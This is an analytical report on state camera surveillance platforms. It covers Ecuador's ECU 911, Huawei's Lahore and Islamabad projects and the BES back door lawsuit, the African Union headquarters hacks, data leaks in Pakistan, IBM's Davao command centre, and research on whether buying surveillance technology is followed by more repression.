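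Some cities resisted. That September, ECU 911 accused a municipal company in Guayaquil, whose mayor was in a dispute with the government, of blocking 16,000 cameras (Primicias, *El ECU 911 asegura que 16.000 cámaras de vigilancia de Guayaquil*, 2024). By August 2026, 50 local governments had connected about 21,000 cameras (Merizalde, *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911*, 2026). With its own cameras, ECU 911 had roughly 27,000, a little over half the planned total.

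The same month, the interior ministry took control of Quito's municipal camera centre, citing stalled contracts and weaknesses in its data centres. Teleamazonas' *Pabel Muñoz* (2026) quotes the city's mayor as replying that nobody had misused the cameras and that ECU 911 already had access to them. If he was right about that access, the takeover mainly changed who ran the centre, because ECU 911 could already see the video.

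The government has also widened its monitoring of political activity online. In September 2025 the interior ministry announced an intelligence unit to monitor "digital calls" and prevent outbreaks of violence. Autonomía Digital's *Special Civil Intelligence Unit to Monitor Digital Calls to Action?* (2025) warns that such a unit could track hashtags, keywords and the locations attached to posts. The unit is separate from ECU 911, and there is no documented case of it using street cameras. But the cameras would be useful to it, because officers could use a post calling people to a square to decide which camera to watch.

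Legislators have been considering a law on video surveillance. In June 2026 ECU 911's director, Juan Carlos Paladines, asked them for access to other public and private cameras in specific cases and within legal limits, according to the Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. The law could also settle whether intelligence officers may watch live video and who oversees them when they do.

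On 29 November 2026, while Ecuadorians voted, ECU 911 assigned 1,285 cameras exclusively to the areas around polling places. Its operators could send police to a fight or an ambulance to someone who had collapsed. An intelligence officer watching the same footage would see who had come to vote and with whom.

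## Who outside the police has obtained the data

In Ecuador, the country's own government agents watched the emergency cameras. In Lahore, a contractor alleged that Huawei, the platform's foreign supplier, could reach police data from China. The contractor, Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small software company in Buena Park, California, sued Huawei in a US federal court on 11 August 2021. It said Huawei had required it to install a copy of Lahore's data exchange software in China, with full access to the data in Lahore.

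Outsiders can also get a platform's data when a foreign government hacks the system, local staff leak what they see, or criminals break in and sell what they find. The evidence is clearest for leaks by staff.

### The copy in Suzhou

Huawei hired BES in 2016 to help it win the Lahore contract. Huawei's US$150 million bid beat Western competitors, including Motorola Solutions and Nokia, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by ProPakistani. BES says it wrote eight software systems for the project. Most of its complaint is about money and trade secrets, according to Daily Sabah's *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan* (2021). BES says Huawei kept its designs, never paid for some of the software and misused its technology in other safe city projects.

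The spying allegation concerns one of the eight, the Data Exchange System, which gathered many agencies' records in one place for police investigations. Commsrisk's *Huawei Accused of Using ‘Backdoor’ to Spy on Pakistan* quotes the complaint's list of what the software joined together:

- police files on criminals, crime reports, stolen vehicles and stolen property
- the national identity database
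- federal tax, customs and excise records
- the register of foreigners
- vehicle fitness certificates
- data from the provincial forensic service

A foreign intelligence service might well find these records more useful than the video. A camera can show that a car passed a junction, and the records could add the owner's name, identity number, tax history and any crime report that mentions the owner.

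The records would also be easier to take than the video, because they are much smaller. As a rough illustration, a camera that sends two megabits a second produces about 22 gigabytes a day, so 8,000 cameras would produce more than 170 terabytes a day, which would be hard to send abroad unnoticed. Five kilobytes of records on each of ten million people would come to 50 gigabytes, a little more than two cameras produce in a day.

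According to the complaint, Huawei first asked BES to send its designs to China for testing, and BES agreed. In March 2017 two senior Huawei officials arrived in Pakistan unannounced and demanded that BES install a duplicate of the exchange system in Huawei's Chinese laboratory, this time "not merely for testing purposes". BES emailed Huawei to ask for written approval from Lahore's command centre. Huawei replied that a test did not need approval, and threatened to withhold payments and end the contracts. Huawei later said it had obtained the approval but, according to BES, refused to show proof. BES then installed the copy in Suzhou, in eastern China.

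Huawei acknowledged setting up a separate version of the Lahore system in China. It said this was a test version, "physically isolated from the customer's live network", so it could not have extracted any data. The two sides disagree about whether this version was connected to Lahore.

The email supports BES's account of the argument over approval, and BES wrote it before the two companies went to court. But in the passage the Journal quoted, BES asks about moving "this technology" out of the command centre and does not mention live access to data. In its complaint, BES is also less certain about the alleged spying than about the installation, which it carried out itself. It alleges "on information and belief" that Huawei used the copy to extract data. US lawyers use that phrase for something their client believes but does not know first-hand. A network log showing records leaving Lahore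 would be far better evidence, but reports of the complaint do not mention one.

Huawei's denial also leaves open whether the Suzhou version held real records, since engineers can test a database with invented records or with a copy of real ones. If it did, Pakistani data had left the country even without any connection to the live network. Adrian Nish, who led threat intelligence at a subsidiary of the British company BAE Systems, told the Journal that suppliers often build duplicates for testing but that "those two systems should not talk to each other".

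BES had reasons to make the allegation as alarming as possible. It was no longer operating and had no revenue, and Commsrisk notes that lawyers sometimes add scandalous claims to push the other side to settle. But the allegation also reflects badly on BES, which was admitting that it had built the alleged back door itself.

### What the Punjab authority found

The Punjab Safe Cities Authority asked Huawei for an explanation and introduced a "data security check" on the company. The authority's chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, said there was no evidence so far that Huawei had stolen data. According to Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* (2021), he also said that a third-party audit had found no breach and that the authority had developed its own firewall.

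Dawn names neither the auditor nor the period the audit covered. A 2021 inspection could easily miss a connection opened in 2017 and later closed, unless the authority had kept its network logs. Khan also said, as reassurance, that Huawei had access only to the city's cameras and held no other data, which means the customer itself confirmed that its supplier could reach the cameras.

The Punjab Safe Cities Authority was in a dispute with Huawei over maintenance at the time, so it had some reason to publicise any breach it found. However, a breach would also have embarrassed the authority, which could watch Huawei closely but could not do without it. They settled the dispute in December 2022, and Huawei agreed to send engineers to restore the whole system at its own expense. Khan said Huawei's proprietary technology had made its support "inevitable" (Punjab Safe Cities Authority, *PSCA and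 Chinese Company Huawei Signed Settlement Agreement*, 2022).

That settlement did not involve BES. The two companies had been fighting in Pakistan for three years before the US filing, according to Today's General Counsel's *U.S. Tech Company Sues Huawei Over Pakistani Project* (2021). Huawei applied for arbitration in Islamabad in September 2018, and the process was still going on in August 2021. Daily Times gives the California case number as 8:21-cv-01330. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement in either country since then, so no court is known to have tested the back door allegation.

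### Wi-Fi cards in the camera cabinets

In 2017, the year in which BES says Huawei demanded the copy, the authority told Huawei to remove Wi-Fi cards from the platform. Project staff had found the cards in the street cabinets that serve the cameras, where Huawei had placed them behind other equipment. Huawei had installed 1,800 of these cabinets. Two people who worked on the project told the BBC about the cards, and Citi Newsroom carries the BBC's 2019 report.

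Huawei said there had been a "misunderstanding" and that the cards provided diagnostic information. The authority understood that an engineer beside a cabinet could use the Wi-Fi to find a fault without opening the door. One of the BBC's sources doubted this, because Huawei had never supplied an app that used the link and staff could already manage the cabinets remotely through the main network. The authority said Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bid, but a source called the reference obscure.

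An innocent explanation for the cards is plausible. Alan Woodward, a British security expert, told the BBC that sellers often install extra equipment so that they can offer more services later, but that any extra remote connection also gives an attacker another way in. Wi-Fi usually carries no more than about a hundred metres, so a card could not have sent video to China by itself. Somebody parked nearby, however, might have used it to get into the cabinet's equipment and perhaps from there into the network. Huawei's engineers had less need of this route because they maintained the main network.

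The BBC reported no evidence that the cards had created a vulnerability, and Huawei removed them before anyone had tested whether an attacker could exploit them. The authority said Huawei had complied promptly. If Huawei removed all of them that year, they were gone before the platform opened in January 2018.

Ali writes in *Life under Big Brother's watch* that, according to the authority's own documents, Huawei received all the cameras' information directly through an extra card. He adds that independent sources could neither confirm nor deny this, and the BBC's account does not support it.

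### What Chinese law could require of a supplier

A supplier's access matters more if its government can order it to use that access. China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know about it. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free expression group based in London, lists this law and the Cybersecurity Law among those that oblige people and institutions in China to carry out censorship and surveillance. Huawei has repeatedly said that it would never spy for any government.

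The law allows the Chinese state to ask for foreign police data, but it is not evidence that the state has done so. The law does not give a company technical access it lacks, so the risk is much lower for a customer that controls every remote connection. The customer also has to check the supplier's software updates, because these could open a new connection.

The secrecy rule makes a company's denials less informative, because a company that had handed over data would have to deny it too. BES alleges that Huawei made its demand in March 2017, three months before the law took effect.

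Huawei staff reportedly helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia with surveillance. The documented help was for those governments, not for Beijing. No public evidence shows that Huawei passed data from a safe city platform to the Chinese state.

### The African Union headquarters

The best-known cases of alleged Chinese state spying come from an office building, not a police platform. China built the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa as a gift. On 26 January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that data from the building's servers had gone to Shanghai every night from January 2012 to January 2017.

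According to a Le Monde report translated in *China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017* (Opalo, 2018), the African Union's small computer unit noticed in January 2017 that its servers were busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were empty. A technician investigated and found that the data was going to servers more than 8,000 kilometres away. Le Monde also reported a back door in the building's computer system and microphones hidden in desks and walls (The China Project, *China denies report of bugging African Union building*).

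A nightly peak in traffic would not be suspicious by itself, because many organisations schedule backups for the small hours. The destination matters more, and the public evidence for it is the word of several people inside the AU who spoke to Le Monde. They were in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check their account as they could a published traffic log.

China denied the report. Ethiopia's prime minister said he did not believe it and that there was nothing to spy on. One AU diplomat did not deny it, but said that at least the Chinese had "never colonized us". AU officials had the building inspected, according to *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, a database entry from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Le Monde reported that Algeria had taken responsibility for protecting the organisation's data. These steps suggest the AU took the matter more seriously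 than some of the public replies implied.

The evidence is better for the second case, which involved cameras. A Reuters reporter told VOA that on 17 January 2020 Japan's Computer Emergency Response Team, which tracks cyberattacks, warned the AU about unusual traffic between its network and a hacking group known as "Bronze President". AU technicians traced the traffic to servers in the basement of an annex that were sending security camera footage to a website associated with the group. The cameras covered offices, parking areas, corridors and meeting rooms.

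Reuters based its December 2020 report, carried by Carrier Management (2020), on a five-page internal memo. The memo, which the AU did not want to publish, and a warning from an outside technical body are stronger evidence than insiders' recollections, and together they are good evidence that somebody stole the footage. The link to China is less certain because it depends on researchers' judgement about who is behind Bronze President, and hackers can use one another's websites and tools. China dismissed the report. According to CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, it is unclear whether the two incidents are connected.

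China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* argues that it hardly matters who built the AU headquarters, because determined hackers would have got in anyway. This is convincing for the 2020 theft, in which hackers took over the AU's own servers, but less convincing for the 2018 case, because a builder would have had an unusually good opportunity to plant microphones in the walls. A city that bought its platform from a supplier outside China would avoid the risk of a Chinese supplier planting devices, but hackers could still break in.

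A police command centre also stores camera footage on networked servers, so hackers could in principle steal it in the same way. After the assassination of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, the Financial Times reported that intelligence on his movements had come partly from Tehran's traffic and security cameras, according to Profit's *Officials claim Islamabad Safe City Cameras are not using Israeli software* (2026). Cameras that a government installs to watch its population can therefore help a foreign power find its leaders. Profit says the cameras ran software of Israeli origin but does not otherwise explain how anyone obtained the footage.

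That report led Pakistani journalists to ask what software was running on Islamabad's cameras, which Huawei had supplied. A senior police official confirmed that the platform had used BriefCam, a program that searches video for particular people, vehicles and events, from June 2021 to October 2022. Researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem developed the technology behind BriefCam, and the Japanese company Canon bought its maker in 2018.

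It is unclear how Islamabad got the software. Profit reported that it came already installed in the cameras, but an official said the authority had obtained it through Canon for a trial. Other news reports mention its use as late as 2023, which an official called a mistake. There is no evidence that Islamabad footage reached Israel, but the only public sources for when the software stopped running are unnamed officials.

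### Pictures from the control room

Most people who can view police video do so with a login, not through a back door. In January 2019, pictures of couples in cars, apparently taken by police cameras, spread on Pakistani social media. Islamabad's police contacted the cars' owners. Dawn's *Leaked Safe City images spark concern among citizens* (2019) reports that one owner said the picture had been taken in Lahore, and another had sold his car to someone who lived there. The Express Tribune's *Police deny photos are of Islamabad* (2019) reports that a third, a doctor from another city, had visited Lahore from 7 to 12 December 2018.

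The Islamabad police had a reason to blame another city, but three owners' accounts all pointed to Lahore. The Punjab authority denied that the pictures were from its cameras, according to Digital Rights Monitor, and told the BBC that nobody from its office was involved. The pictures probably come from Lahore, and the authority's network is the most likely source. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked them.

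The activist Salman Sufi petitioned the Lahore High Court in 2019 after several incidents in which blackmailers threatened women with camera footage or secretly filmed videos. The petition also covered recordings made in internet cafes and cinemas, so not every case involved the police. In January 2022 the judge expressed serious concern about images from the authority's cameras going viral, according to Dawn's *LHC asks PSCA to probe video picture leaks* (2022). He told the petitioner's lawyer to list the breaches and ordered the authority to hold a preliminary inquiry, which left it to investigate its own staff.

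The clearest case is in Islamabad, where a senior police officer told Dawn anonymously that photographs of girls had leaked from the city's cameras in 2016, the year the platform was completed. Four people were found guilty and dismissed. The officer said pictures could no longer be leaked from the control room, and a colleague listed the safeguards: individual passwords, a log of every use, no internet, and a ban on phones and memory sticks. However, the officer added that three other authorities also used and controlled the cameras, and the control room's ban on phones would not prevent leaks from their offices.

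Other parts of the state have access too. Punjab's safety app for women asks users for their name, address, phone number and identity card number, and more than 10,000 people had downloaded it by early 2021. The authority's privacy policy ruled out access by any private group, but Khan told Ali that intelligence agencies and the armed forces could see the information when they needed it. He also acknowledged that there was "still a long way to go" to stop intelligence officials from interfering in the authority's work. This sharing is authorised, but it may affect the app's users in much the same way as a leak.

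Ordinary citizens have found it far harder to get data. Yasir Latif Hamdani, a lawyer, told Ali that several people had tried to get Islamabad's camera records to find out who had abducted a police officer, Tahir Dawar, and a journalist, Matiullah Jan. They failed because the access-to-information law exempts the security agencies. Khan thought citizens should not have access even to information about themselves, because it related to national security.

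The Punjab authority adopted its own data protection procedures in 2020, replacing regulations from 2016 that had several gaps. Ahmed judged the new procedures inadequate without a national data protection law, which Pakistan was still drafting in 2021.

### Break-ins and stolen records

In 2019 somebody stole data on thousands of people from a server of the Punjab Information Technology Board, a provincial agency, and sold it through Facebook groups. The server was linked to the safe city authority. Ali, citing the Pakistani technology site TechJuice, reports that the data included identity card details, family information, criminal records, phone usage and the details of tenants and hotel guests. This is the closest documented parallel to what BES feared, because the data combined personal records from several sources and buyers needed only a Facebook account. It is unclear whether the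 thief was a hacker or an employee.

In May 2024 an intruder entered the main server of Islamabad's safe city authority and then the criminal records server. Dawn's *Islamabad Safe City's online system shut down after hacking attempt* reports that after the firewall raised an alert, the authority shut down several servers, including those for complaints, criminal records and staff. The authority had no backup servers, so the police applications that ran on these servers stopped working and were still offline two days later.

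Police officers blamed neglect. They said staff had used simple, common passwords, most of the software was out of date, and its licences had expired years earlier. The police spokesman called the incident an attempt and said the authority had closed every login as a precaution, including those of police stations and senior officers. The officers' account is probably more accurate, because it is more detailed and less flattering to their own force. Neither the officers nor the spokesman said who the intruder was or whether any records were copied.

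The officers said the cameras themselves were safe because they ran on separate lines that were not online, and could be accessed only with an official's user name and password. Separate lines do protect against attackers on the internet. But by the officers' own account, weak passwords had just let somebody into the rest of the system. If staff used the same passwords for the cameras, anyone who reached a terminal on the separate lines could have logged in, and the log would have recorded the intruder as a police officer.

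## Which governments buy, and whether repression rises afterwards

Ugandan police used cameras to look for protesters, and Ecuador's intelligence agency watched live video from the emergency network. But reporters tend to investigate countries where they already suspect abuse, so cases like these do not show whether the average buyer becomes more repressive. Researchers have studied this by surveying many buyers and by comparing buyers with other countries.

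### The survey of eleven African countries

The US$2 billion figure for African spending on smart surveillance comes from the March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS). Members of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 countries, mapped who supplied the cameras, what governments paid, which laws applied and how the authorities reportedly used the systems. The Open Society Foundation, which supports human rights groups, funded the work, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

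Nigeria spent the most, at more than US$470 million, followed by Mauritius with US$456 million and Kenya with US$219 million, according to the IDS press release carried by IPS. These three account for more than half of the total. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent about US$350 per person, compared with about US$4 in Kenya and US$2 in Nigeria. Mauritian voters have repeatedly replaced their government in elections, so heavy spending alone is not a sign of autocracy.

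The researchers call the total a minimum because they found no figures for two of the eleven countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. The eleven include Algeria, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Governments also often keep surveillance spending secret. In an earlier study, the Institute of Development Studies found that Ghana, Morocco and Zambia had each spent more than US$250 million on safe cities with Chinese equipment. Ghana and Morocco are not among the eleven, so adding them brings the known total to at least US$2.5 billion. Much of Nigeria's spending appears to have gone to a phone network, though, so the amount spent on cameras is less certain than the total suggests.

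The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. This does not show that the cameras failed, because neither Kenya nor Uganda has released the data needed for a test. According to the press release, Zambia and Senegal bought systems although they have no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. Wairagala Wakabi, the study's co-editor, was more cautious in an interview with CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, saying that both countries had "relatively low terrorism threats". His version is more believable, since a capital city without terrorism can still have many robberies.

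Claims about political misuse also vary in strength. The press release says that government critics in Zimbabwe fear facial recognition is being used to target them, but Wakabi said the authorities there were using it to suppress dissent. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reported that the eleven governments used Chinese systems primarily to monitor activists and stifle opposition. Establishing the primary use would require records of how often operators used the systems for each purpose, and the published summaries of the study mention none.

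All eleven governments in the study bought surveillance systems, so there is no comparison group. The study can show that these governments harass their critics, but not that they do so more than they would have without the systems.

### Where Mozambique put its cameras

The study's most specific allegation concerns Mozambique, where, according to the press release, the government installed smart cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. Wakabi said it had "reportedly" done so. If true, this would suggest political intent even without evidence that an operator had spied on anyone.

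Global Voices' *Welcome to Mozambique* (2016), drawing on reporting by the newspaper Canal de Moçambique, says the government had begun installing 450 cameras in the capital, Maputo, and the neighbouring city of Matola. The project reportedly also included plans to wiretap the public. The government gave the contract, without considering other offers, to a company belonging to a son of the former president Armando Guebuza. That company hired ZTE to do the work.

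Police may put cameras in opposition areas for reasons other than targeting the opposition. Opposition parties often do best in large cities, which also have the most traffic and street crime, so a police force that ignored politics could put its cameras in the same places. A fairer test would compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and traffic to see whether those that voted for the opposition got more cameras. Election results by polling station and a survey of visible cameras might be enough to do this.

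The contract also suggests a financial motive, apart from crime control or repression, because a deal without competing bids can enrich the people who arrange it even if the cameras never work.

### What kinds of government buy

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, assembled 1,636 sales of surveillance AI from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. They began with the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, then searched company websites and news reports, and checked each sale by hand. The buyers include private companies as well as governments. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215.

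Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought this technology an average of 18 times each, compared with 8.5 times for autocracies and weak democracies. But autocracies and weak democracies made a much larger share of their purchases from China. They bought an average of 2.2 systems from China and 0.8 from the United States, while mature democracies bought 1.6 from China and 2.4 from the United States.

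The researchers compared these sales with trade in other advanced products, such as robotics and genomics, to separate a preference for surveillance AI from ordinary trade patterns. They also tested whether purchases rose in years of political unrest, using counts of unrest from news reports. The main estimates are below, in percentage points, with 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors. "More unrest" means one standard deviation more, roughly a typical difference in the data.

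| What the researchers compared | Change in the chance of a sale | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese sales to autocracies and weak democracies, against sales to mature democracies | +22 | +2 to +42 |
| US sales, same comparison | −2 | −17 to +14 |
| Chinese sales to autocracies and weak democracies in a year of more unrest | +7 | −1 to +15 |
| Same, allowing for each country's trend, trade and GDP | +10 | 0 to +19 |
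| Chinese smart city sales in a year of more unrest | +4 | −1 to +9 |
| Same, allowing for trend, trade and GDP | +6 | 0 to +11 |

China's tilt towards less democratic buyers is probably real, but it could be anywhere from slight to very large. The evidence for a link with unrest is weaker, because the link is only just distinguishable from chance even after the adjustments. Other checks give it some support. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest, mature democracies did not buy more in years of unrest, and no other advanced technology showed the same pattern, although Chinese arms sales did.

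Beraja and colleagues' measure of unrest includes some repression. It counts protests and violence, but also threats, coercion and investigations, and one of their sample headlines is about police in Laos arresting eight activists. A government that cracked down on a quiet population and bought cameras in the same year would therefore add to the correlation between unrest and purchases. The finding is stronger evidence that governments buy in years of political conflict than that protests make them buy.

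Company announcements are also an imperfect record of sales. American firms may be less willing than Chinese ones to publicise sales to autocracies. The researchers got very similar results when they left the United States out of their comparisons of China with other exporters, but any sales that companies kept secret are still missing from the data.

### What happened after the purchases

Beraja and colleagues then compared the quality of elections around 2006 and around 2019 in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Their index covered whether the opposition could run freely, whether media coverage was fair, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors attended. Election quality declined more in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Each additional standard deviation of these imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 points, close to the typical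 difference between two of these countries. Smart city purchases alone were also associated with a decline, but a smaller one.

They suggest that both the imports and the decline resulted from governments trying to strengthen their control, and do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They also report that only 1 of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. With so few countries, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would appear by chance about 11% of the time.

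Carter and Carter make the stronger claim that Huawei's technology itself increases digital repression in autocracies. They studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about US$1.6 billion, in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017. For each buyer, they compared actual repression with an estimate of what it would have been without the project. In autocracies, digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, website filtering and the targeting of people for online content all increased. They found none of these effects in democracies, and they attribute this to courts, legislatures, independent media and civil society.

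IDS's legal findings are consistent with that explanation. Almost none of the eleven African countries have specific laws on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update, and independent oversight bodies are absent. But democracies and autocracies differ less sharply than the main result suggests. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research by CDDRL, a Stanford centre that studies democracy, notes that democracies weakened by leaders with authoritarian ambitions, such as India, seem more likely to shut down the internet or monitor media. But they were unlikely to use Huawei technology to block websites or arrest people for what they did online.

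All four outcomes concern online activity, and the equipment behind them is mostly in the telephone network. Carter and Carter describe devices that inspect internet traffic and can block it, which Huawei generally installs as part of those networks. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, at least 18 of which have used them for censorship. Because street cameras cannot filter websites, the study is evidence about what Huawei's technology as a whole does in an autocracy, but provides little evidence about safe city cameras in particular.

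### Governments that expect trouble

A government that expects unrest has reason both to buy surveillance systems and to arrest more people. If researchers find more arrests in countries that bought these systems, the cause may be the expected unrest rather than the equipment. Economists call this a selection problem, because governments choose whether to buy.

In a hypothetical example, two autocracies each arrest 50 activists a year. One expects a disputed election, buys cameras and arrests 100 activists the next year. The other stays calm and still arrests 50. A difference-in-differences estimate of the cameras' effect would be 50 extra arrests. But if the first government would have made 90 arrests without the cameras, using informants and tapped phones, the cameras added only ten.

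In Cameroon, it would be hard to tell whether surveillance increased repression. In February 2017, during a violent crisis in the country's English-speaking regions, the government announced a Huawei contract on the front page of its main newspaper. According to Carter and Carter, the contract covered 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices with cameras and nine command centres. If arrests rose afterwards, the crisis would explain the rise at least as well as the cameras.

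Carter and Carter reduce this problem with a method called generalized synthetic control. It uses non-buyers to estimate patterns that affected many countries, such as the worldwide spread of internet shutdowns. It then uses the years before each purchase to estimate how closely the buyer followed those patterns, and projects how much repression the buyer would have had without the purchase. If repression was already rising faster in the buyer than elsewhere, the projection will include that rise, which a simple difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly attribute to the purchase.

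But the method cannot account for a government changing its plans when it buys. If a president faces sudden protests, orders surveillance equipment and starts arresting people in the same year, data from earlier years would not predict the arrests, so the estimate would include them as an effect of the equipment. Beraja and colleagues found signs of this timing, with purchases concentrated in the year of unrest. This is a reason to doubt how much of the increase Carter and Carter found came from Huawei's technology.

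Carter and Carter also found no evidence that expanding digital infrastructure in general was associated with more repression. This makes it unlikely that repression increased simply because more people were online. It does not rule out selection, because a government planning a crackdown might choose Huawei for that purpose and still buy ordinary phone masts for other reasons.

Several designs would do better:

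- Compare governments whose projects went ahead with those whose projects stalled for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a lender running out of money. Both groups wanted the equipment, but only one got it.
- Measure from the date the system started working. If repression rises when the contract is signed, years before any camera is switched on, the government's intentions are the likelier cause.
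- Compare districts within one country as cameras reach them, as researchers did for crime in Medellín.
- Look at different kinds of arrest. Street cameras might help police identify people who attended a march, but should do little to help them find an anonymous blogger. If both kinds of arrest rise equally, the cameras probably did not cause the increase.

Less democratic governments buy disproportionately from China. This finding is only about who buys, so it holds even if the buyers were already more inclined to repress. The evidence that Huawei technology increases online repression is weaker. It rests on a serious comparison, but the estimated increase probably includes some repression that would have happened anyway. Neither paper isolates the effect of street cameras, so whether safe city platforms make governments more repressive remains unknown.

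### Chinese promotion or local demand

In May 2019 the chairman of the US House intelligence committee, Adam Schiff, said that China's exports gave other countries the tools "to emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". Greitens (2020) quotes this warning in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, but attributes the spread to conditions in the buying countries as well as China's own interests. Restricting Chinese exports might stop the spread if supply drives it, but if demand does, buyers would look for another supplier.

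Those who emphasise the role of suppliers can point to China's official promotion and credit. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* reports that the Chinese government launched its "Digital Silk Road" programme in 2015 and that sixteen African governments use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies had supplied all eleven countries in the IDS study. The IDS researchers set out to map Chinese surveillance technology, so this finding is weaker evidence than it sounds.

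Nigeria, Ecuador and Kenya had all bought their systems before the Digital Silk Road began in 2015, so the programme did not start the trade. It may have sped up later sales.

Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar who has studied Chinese telecommunications projects in several African countries, has argued that African governments largely used Chinese money and equipment to pursue their own plans. Similarly, Ecuadorian officials modelled their ECU 911 system on those of several countries.

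Bulelani Jili takes a position between the two in DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa* (2023). He agrees that African leaders choose these systems because they are available, affordable and expected to fix gaps in infrastructure and security. But he warns that talk of African agency "romanticizes" the choice if it ignores the constraints on it. For example, a ministry with a real crime problem may have only one affordable offer.

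The two cross-country papers partly disagree about which governments buy. Beraja and colleagues found that less democratic countries were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, but countries receiving Chinese aid were not. Carter and Carter found that prior Chinese aid, a large market and demand for cheap telecommunications predicted Huawei projects, but regime type did not. The difference may come from what they counted. Carter and Carter used AidData's records of Chinese development finance, which cover ordinary phone networks as well as surveillance, and most governments want cheap phone networks. Beraja and colleagues counted only surveillance technology, much of it sold without a state loan.

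Local events seem to have more influence on whether and when a government buys cameras, while price and credit seem to have more influence on which supplier it chooses. Kenya bought cameras after the Westgate attack. Uganda chose between two Chinese bidders but borrowed most of the money from a British bank, so Chinese state credit was not essential there. Countries with no domestic investment in AI bought more from China, according to Beraja and colleagues, which suggests that some governments import simply because no local company makes what they want.

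### An American command centre in Davao

A non-Chinese company supplied Davao, a city of about 1.6 million people in the southern Philippines, while people linked to the police were killing suspects there. Rodrigo Duterte was mayor for most of the two decades before he became president in 2016. In 2009 Human Rights Watch reported that death squads in Davao were killing drug dealers, petty criminals and street children, and found evidence that officials and police were involved in some of the killings. Duterte has denied any connection to them.

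In June 2012 IBM announced an agreement to upgrade the police command centre in Davao City, in the Philippines. Rodrigo Duterte was then vice mayor, and his daughter Sara was mayor. According to MindaNews, the contract was worth 128 million pesos, or just over US$3 million, and the system opened in June 2013. The Intercept's *Inside the Video Surveillance Program IBM Built for Philippine Strongman Rodrigo Duterte* (2019) describes how IBM placed the city's cameras on a digital map and linked police, traffic and defence staff. IBM's software tagged people and cars by size, colour, speed and direction, so an operator could search hours of video for, say, a red car heading north.

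Sayaji Shinde, a former IBM sales leader, told The Intercept that the Dutertes were very keen on public security, and that IBM had won them over partly by promising that the project would be "highlighted globally". Local demand and IBM's promotion thus both played a part in Davao, with no Chinese company or loan involved.

Three police and city security officials said the system had helped Duterte's campaign against drugs. Manuel Gaerlan, a former regional police chief, said it was like having more officers on the ground, and that police could put more cameras in drug areas. Another official said police used the cameras to catch people smoking and jaywalking. A former army security consultant claimed that police had also used the system to gather intelligence on the opposition, but he spoke anonymously and offered no example.

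It is not known whether the system helped anyone carry out a killing. The consultant said only that he couldn't rule it out. In 2016 gunmen killed Artemio Jimenez, a neighbourhood leader who had discovered he was on a drug watchlist, and police never explained how the killers had found him. The killers could have used the cameras, but the death squads had been finding people for years before IBM arrived, partly from lists and photographs.

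Documented death squad killings did not increase after the system opened. Local activists counted 61 in 2012, the year before, and activists counted at least 213 from 2013 to late 2016, or about 55 a year. These are minimum counts, perhaps by different groups, and the comparison is only between before and after, so they cannot show that the system had no effect. They are consistent with a city government that would have tolerated the killings with or without IBM's software.

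The two sides also dispute what IBM supplied. IBM says that it has not supplied technology to the centre since 2012 and never supplied facial recognition. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the centre's 2013 opening unless IBM had delivered everything beforehand. The head of the city's emergency centre said that an IBM tool for capturing faces was planned but never formally deployed, but a promotional video from February 2015 shows the tool picking out the faces of pedestrians in Davao. IBM's claim about facial recognition could still be literally true, because a tool can capture faces without matching them to names.

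Chinese suppliers offer poorer governments large systems on credit, which IBM did not offer Davao. IBM's US$3 million contract upgraded a centre the city already had, while Uganda's Huawei network cost more than forty times as much. By late 2018 the Philippines had reportedly secured a 20-billion-peso loan for thousands of cameras in Davao and greater Manila, to be installed with a Chinese firm. BRI Monitor's *Are the Risks of the SAFE Philippines Project Worth the Potential Benefits* (2024) traces that project back to IBM's centre in Davao, so the government was interested in video surveillance before it turned to a Chinese supplier.

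The wider data also suggest that the buyer's institutions matter more than the supplier's nationality. When autocracies and weak democracies imported surveillance AI in years of unrest, their elections deteriorated by about as much with American imports (0.67 points) as with Chinese ones (0.56 points). The American estimate is less certain, however, and could be zero. Mature democracies that bought from China showed no consistent decline. A direct test would compare Huawei systems with similar American or European ones in similar autocracies, whereas Carter and Carter's comparison is with general digital infrastructure.

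IBM has since banned surveillance AI exports to some countries based on their type of government, according to Beraja and colleagues. Such a rule would probably not have stopped the Davao sale, because the Philippines in 2012 held competitive national elections and would count as a mature democracy on the researchers' scale. Human Rights Watch had published the warning signs about the city's police force three years earlier.

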